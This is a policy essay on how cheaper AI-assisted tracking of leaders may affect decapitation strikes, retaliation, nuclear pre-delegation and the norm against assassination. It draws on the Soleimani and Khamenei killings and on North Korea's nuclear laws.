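An attacker who has just located a leader may rush to strike before the leader moves. In 2003 the United States started its invasion of Iraq early after it thought it had located Saddam Hussein, as Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt recall in Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* The bombs missed him. Israel and the United States also brought their 2026 attack forward to strike during Khamenei's meeting.

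In both cases, however, the attackers had already prepared for war, so the sighting changed the hour of the attack more than the decision to attack. Israel's decision not to strike Khamenei in June 2025, when it could already track his meetings, is also evidence against this mechanism.

Better tracking could even reduce the pressure to strike quickly. Suppose killing a leader is worth 100 to an attacker, and waiting a week for talks is worth 20. If the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding the leader again, waiting loses an expected 50, so it should strike now. If the chance is 90 percent, waiting loses only 10, so it does better to let the talks continue.

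That advantage disappears if the leader responds by hiding. Mojtaba Khamenei stays out of sight, so an intelligence service that found him once would have little confidence that it could find him again. Cheap tracking may therefore reduce the pressure to strike quickly at first and increase it once leaders adapt.

Usher argues that a leader who believes he is on a strike list also feels pressure and will act first rather than wait for proof. This is most dangerous if he fears losing control of powerful weapons as well as his life. Usher's claim is still a prediction, since neither the Soleimani nor the Khamenei case shows a leader starting a war for this reason.

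### Six years of revenge for Soleimani

An American drone killed Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, outside Baghdad's airport on 3 January 2020. Days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at the Ain al-Assad airbase in Iraq, leaving more than 100 Americans with traumatic brain injuries, according to Al Jazeera's *What are Iran’s weapons as it fights the US and Israel?* No Americans died, and Trump did not strike back.

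Senior Iranian officials then authorised attempts to kill Trump, his secretary of state and his national security adviser, even after they had left office, according to the South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026). Iran had other grievances against these men, including American sanctions, but the choice of targets is consistent with retaliation in kind.

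The Soleimani case shows that killing a famous general need not start a full-scale war. But the threat to American officials lasted for years, so the month after the strike showed only part of the consequences. A government deciding on a strike can easily overlook such long-term risks.

### Iran's response in 2026

Iran responded far more violently after the attack that killed Khamenei. Within about three days it had fired more than 400 ballistic missiles and almost 1,000 drones at the Arab states of the Persian Gulf (Salem, *Iran’s ferocious retaliation for US-Israeli strikes has rattled its neighbors*). They hit airports, hotels and energy plants, including in countries that had urged Trump not to attack. Iran's defence ministry promised "no mercy or forgiveness in taking revenge for the leader" (GBH, 2026). Hezbollah and Iraqi militias soon joined in, and one militia claimed a drone attack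 on American troops at Baghdad's airport (WTOP, *US and Israel pound Iran as Trump signals willingness to talk*, 2026).

The twelve-day war of June 2025 offers a rough comparison. Israel killed Iran's top commanders but left Khamenei alive. Iran fired at Israel, and at a US base in Qatar after American bombers joined the war, but it did not bombard its neighbours' cities. If Khamenei's death were the only difference between the two wars, it would be a strong candidate for the cause of the escalation.

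Iran might have attacked the Gulf states in 2026 even if Khamenei had survived, because there were other differences from 2025. The United States attacked from the first hour, and Trump called on Iranians to take back their government, so Iran's rulers could reasonably think they were fighting for survival. Salem reports that Iran had warned for weeks, while Khamenei was alive, that it would not repeat the "restraint" of 2025.

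Iran also had a practical reason to widen the war. Gambrell, Rising and colleagues (2026) reported that Iran announced the closure of the Strait of Hormuz on the first day, and that Mojtaba Khamenei vowed in his first public statement as leader to use the closure as leverage. An analysis from the Hoover Institution compares this with the Houthis' earlier attacks on Red Sea shipping, which showed that a weaker force could disrupt a major trade route without defeating the US Navy. On this view, Iran was making the war more damaging for its enemies, as it would probably have done after any large attack.

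The killing probably made Iran's leaders angrier and more frightened, but it was only one of several causes of the regional war. Its clearest separate effect may again be a long campaign of revenge. After his father's funeral in July, Mojtaba said that vengeance "must inevitably be carried out" against criminals whose names were on a list. The Week's *Who are the 13 world leaders in Iran's kill list?* (2026) reports that a newspaper owned by Tehran's city government published a graphic of 13 foreign leaders, including Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu and several European heads of government, though the graphic was not an order to kill them.

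Reports of actual plots may also be unreliable. That month, Israel told the United States that Iran was planning to assassinate Trump, according to Ynet's *Israel warned US of suspected Iranian plot to assassinate Trump, report says* (2026). But American officials did not find the intelligence entirely credible, according to Al Bawaba's *Israel claims of Iran plot to kill Trump* (2026).

AI that makes people easier to find would help Iran less against an American president than against his subordinates. Everyone knows where the president lives, and bodyguards are the main obstacle to killing him. A retired official or a general with little protection is safe partly because a foreign state has trouble tracking his movements. If AI makes retaliation in kind easier, such people will be in the most danger.

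### Orders that outlive the leader

A state that expects to lose its leaders can authorize subordinates in advance to fight on or retaliate without them, which is called pre-delegation. This may deter an attacker who hopes to stop an army from fighting by killing one leader, but it also lets more people start or prolong the fighting by mistake.

Iran used a conventional version in 2026. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said military units had become "independent" and "isolated" and were acting on general instructions received in advance. Salem describes cells launching missiles and drones from across the country under this system, which Iran calls "mosaic defence". Araghchi had a reason to emphasise the units' independence, because it distanced the government from the attacks on its neighbours. The units evidently still obeyed someone, because the heavy fighting stopped in April.

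An accident after Soleimani's death shows the danger. Hours after Iran fired at Ain al-Assad, an Iranian air defence crew expecting an American reply shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then Iran's missile commander, said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

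Nuclear weapons make both sides of this trade-off much more serious. States want their weapons always to work when the leadership orders it and never to go off otherwise. Vipin Narang, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), calls this the always/never problem, a term from Peter Feaver. The problem is old. Eisenhower and some later American presidents gave senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies.

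A simple calculation shows how better targeting makes it worse. Suppose n officers can each order a launch, each has a chance s of surviving a decapitation strike, and each has a chance m of launching by mistake during a crisis. If these chances are independent, then

chance of retaliation = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

chance of a mistaken launch = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With invented values of 30 percent for each officer's chance of surviving (s) and 1 percent for each officer's chance of launching by mistake (m), a single officer gives the state a 30 percent chance of retaliating. Ten officers raise that to 97 percent, but they also raise the chance of a mistaken launch from 1 to 10 percent. If AI helps the attacker find people and each officer's chance of surviving falls to 10 percent, the state would need 34 officers to get back to 97 percent, and the chance of a mistaken launch would rise to 29 percent. A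 state can avoid some of this risk by building better bunkers or requiring two officers to agree, but bunkers cost money and a two-officer rule makes retaliation less certain.

### North Korea prepares to lose Kim

North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces, but if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) explains the clause as a way to deter a decapitation strike, which South Korea and the United States had rehearsed. The law also permits nuclear use when North Korea judges that an attack on its leadership or nuclear command is imminent, so a false warning could lead it to launch a nuclear strike.

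38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes several ways for Kim to pass on launch authority. It considers the law closest to one in which he prepares an order that officers carry out if he fears losing control, so "automatically" probably does not mean that a computer would fire the missiles. Preparing an order this way keeps Kim in control but may fail under the stress of war. If he doubts it will work, he has a reason to use the weapons before he loses them.

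Kim could instead name a successor, but that person might become a rival or decide not to retaliate. Giving the military conditional authority would make retaliation more reliable, but junior commanders might misread the situation, and Kim has shown little trust in his generals. He could also give front-line officers control of only the short-range weapons and keep the long-range missiles for himself, though this carries risks too.

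In 2026 North Korea's constitution mentioned delegation for the first time. Its new Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority" to the state's nuclear command organisation, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). The institute sees a move towards looser control, partly because mobile launchers in remote areas might lose contact with Pyongyang. It repeated that assessment in an August update (Institute for the Study of War, 2026).

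According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article very probably only publicises plans that have existed for years. Both views could be partly right, because the word "may" leaves the decision to Kim, and outsiders do not know what orders he has given.

It is unclear whether the change was a response to Khamenei's death. The constitution South Korea released in May probably combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so its text doesn't show whether Article 89 came before or after the attack on Iran. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, called Iran "the wake-up call" in The News International, but the automatic-strike clause quoted in the same report dates from 2022, and Kim feared decapitation long before AI made people easier to find.

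APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the automatic clause raises the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication. The strongest counterargument is that the clause may deter the attack that would trigger it. An American president who thinks killing Kim would lead to a nuclear strike on Seoul has a strong reason not to do it. The clause could therefore make war less likely in most years but far worse if it happens.

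### Killing the people who could make peace

A successful strike can also remove someone with the authority or the wish to end the war. In mid-March 2026 Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Usher reports that Larijani had been in indirect talks with Washington. His death removed one channel for talks and gave other officials reason to fear that negotiating would not protect them.

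The April ceasefire and the June memorandum still followed Larijani's death. Trump had signalled in early March that he was willing to talk to Iran's new leaders, and Iran found other people to negotiate. The death therefore did not prevent an agreement, though it may have delayed or weakened it.

The agreement soon ran into trouble. In July the Revolutionary Guards fired on a container ship, the United States struck Iran, and Iran attacked its Gulf neighbours and announced that it was closing the strait (Oman Observer, *Iran strikes Gulf neighbours after new US attacks*, 2026). The two sides disagreed about who should control the strait, and that dispute would have been hard to settle no matter which leaders were alive, though a more experienced or trusted negotiator might have prevented the escalation.

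### Can a threat to kill leaders keep the peace?

Leaders who believe they will be killed for crossing a line may not cross it, so cheap targeting could prevent wars. But many deterrence theorists doubt that cheap threats work. They argue that an expensive commitment, such as stationing troops abroad, is believable because a bluffer would not pay for it.

The Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart disagrees, saying in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that drones have three advantages: a state can sustain them through a long conflict, they make precise punishment more certain, and they change the relative costs of war. An enemy can hope to outlast an army that loses soldiers every week, but not a drone campaign that costs the attacker almost nothing. The 259 foreign military officers Zegart surveyed considered costly signals less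 credible than the theory assumes.

Her argument extends naturally to AI that can track a leader for years, but she was mainly concerned with states that have armed drones confronting opponents that don't. Officers' survey responses also do not show that a real leader would give in.

A threat to kill a leader also has to include a believable promise to spare him if he complies. Let r be his chance of dying if he refuses a demand and c his chance of dying if he complies. Complying improves his chance of survival by r − c. If better tracking raises r from 20 to 60 percent while c stays at 10 percent, that benefit grows from 10 to 50 percentage points. But if r is 60 percent and the attacker becomes so willing to kill that c rises to 55 percent, the benefit is only 5 points, and the leader may decide that he has little to lose by refusing.

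Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), make a similar point about drones and terrorist groups. They find that drones are poor tools of coercion because persistent surveillance and low-risk strikes do serious harm but make it hard to give clear assurances of restraint. In Venezuela, Delcy Rodríguez could expect to keep her office if she cooperated, but Iranian officials who saw Larijani die during indirect talks had much less reason to think that cooperation would save them. The threat to kill leaders is probably most useful to a state that rarely carries it out.

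### The norm against killing leaders

The political scientist Ward Thomas has argued that a norm against assassinating foreign rulers took hold in Europe from the seventeenth century, partly because it suited powerful states. Assassination gave small states a cheap way to fight back against powers whose armies could defeat them. Just Security's *Khamenei’s Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* cites Thomas on the "taboo" against killing foreign leaders in peacetime.

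The United States often tested the taboo while denying it had broken it. After bombing Muammar Qaddafi's compound in 1986, officials said they had aimed at a command centre. In 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, fired the Air Force chief of staff for revealing plans to target Saddam Hussein. Brent Scowcroft, then the national security adviser, later admitted that "we targeted all the places where Saddam might have been". In 2026 Trump openly celebrated Khamenei's death. Israel had never before killed a sitting head of state, though by one count it had carried out more than 2,300 targeted killing operations.

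Milanovic and Schmitt think Khamenei was probably a lawful target under the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight once a war has begun. That law permits attacks on members of the armed forces and on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt counts Khamenei as a combatant because he was commander-in-chief and regularly made military decisions, while Milanovic considers him a civilian who took a direct part in hostilities. But both lawyers say that the United States and Israel broke the UN Charter by starting the war, and that this is still a breach even if Khamenei was a lawful target.

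Usher reaches a different conclusion about Khamenei, arguing that he was a head of state and religious authority, not a field commander, and that no armed conflict existed at the time of the strike. He writes that the strike "manufactured the war whose laws it now invokes for cover". Israel could reply that it was already in a continuing armed conflict with Iran, and both attackers could claim self-defence against Iran's nuclear programme and its armed allies. Usher finds the self-defence argument weaker than the one the first Trump administration made for killing Soleimani, whose part in attacks on Americans was well documented.

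Milanovic and Schmitt seem to have the better argument about Khamenei's role under the law of armed conflict, since a ruler who directs military operations should not gain immunity by also holding a religious office. Usher's point about timing is harder to answer, especially for the United States, because Milanovic and Schmitt accept that the country was not in an armed conflict of its own with Iran before that morning. The most inventive defence is that Khamenei was minutes away from taking part in the fighting. Milanovic and Schmitt call this "a novel approach" and add that another state could use it to justify a surprise attack on an American president.

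### Would the fear of retaliation restrain everyone?

If many states can find one another's leaders, each leader has a personal reason to want the taboo on killing leaders restored. A government can be expected to hold back when the added danger to its own leaders outweighs what it gains from a killing. The United States and Israel could strike Khamenei partly because Iran had little ability to strike their leaders in return, and cheap AI could reduce that advantage.

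The record so far is discouraging for the idea that fear of revenge deters attacks on leaders. Iran spent years trying to kill Trump for ordering Soleimani's death, but Trump still joined the attack on Khamenei. Either the threat of revenge does not restrain such decisions, or Iran's threat was too weak to matter. The threat of revenge might restrain leaders more as the technology spreads, but only if the second explanation is right.

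Mutual restraint also requires each side to know who carried out a killing. A missile launch is easy to trace, but a state that hires criminals or supplies a drone to a local group may escape blame, or the victim's side may blame an innocent rival. A leader who is already on a target list gains nothing by holding back unless he believes that doing so will get him removed from it.

Jones and Olken found that an assassination is more likely to change the political system in an autocracy, so autocracies may have the most to lose. Autocrats therefore have a strong interest in a rule that protects heads of state, but they also have the most reason to prepare automatic retaliation in case others break it.
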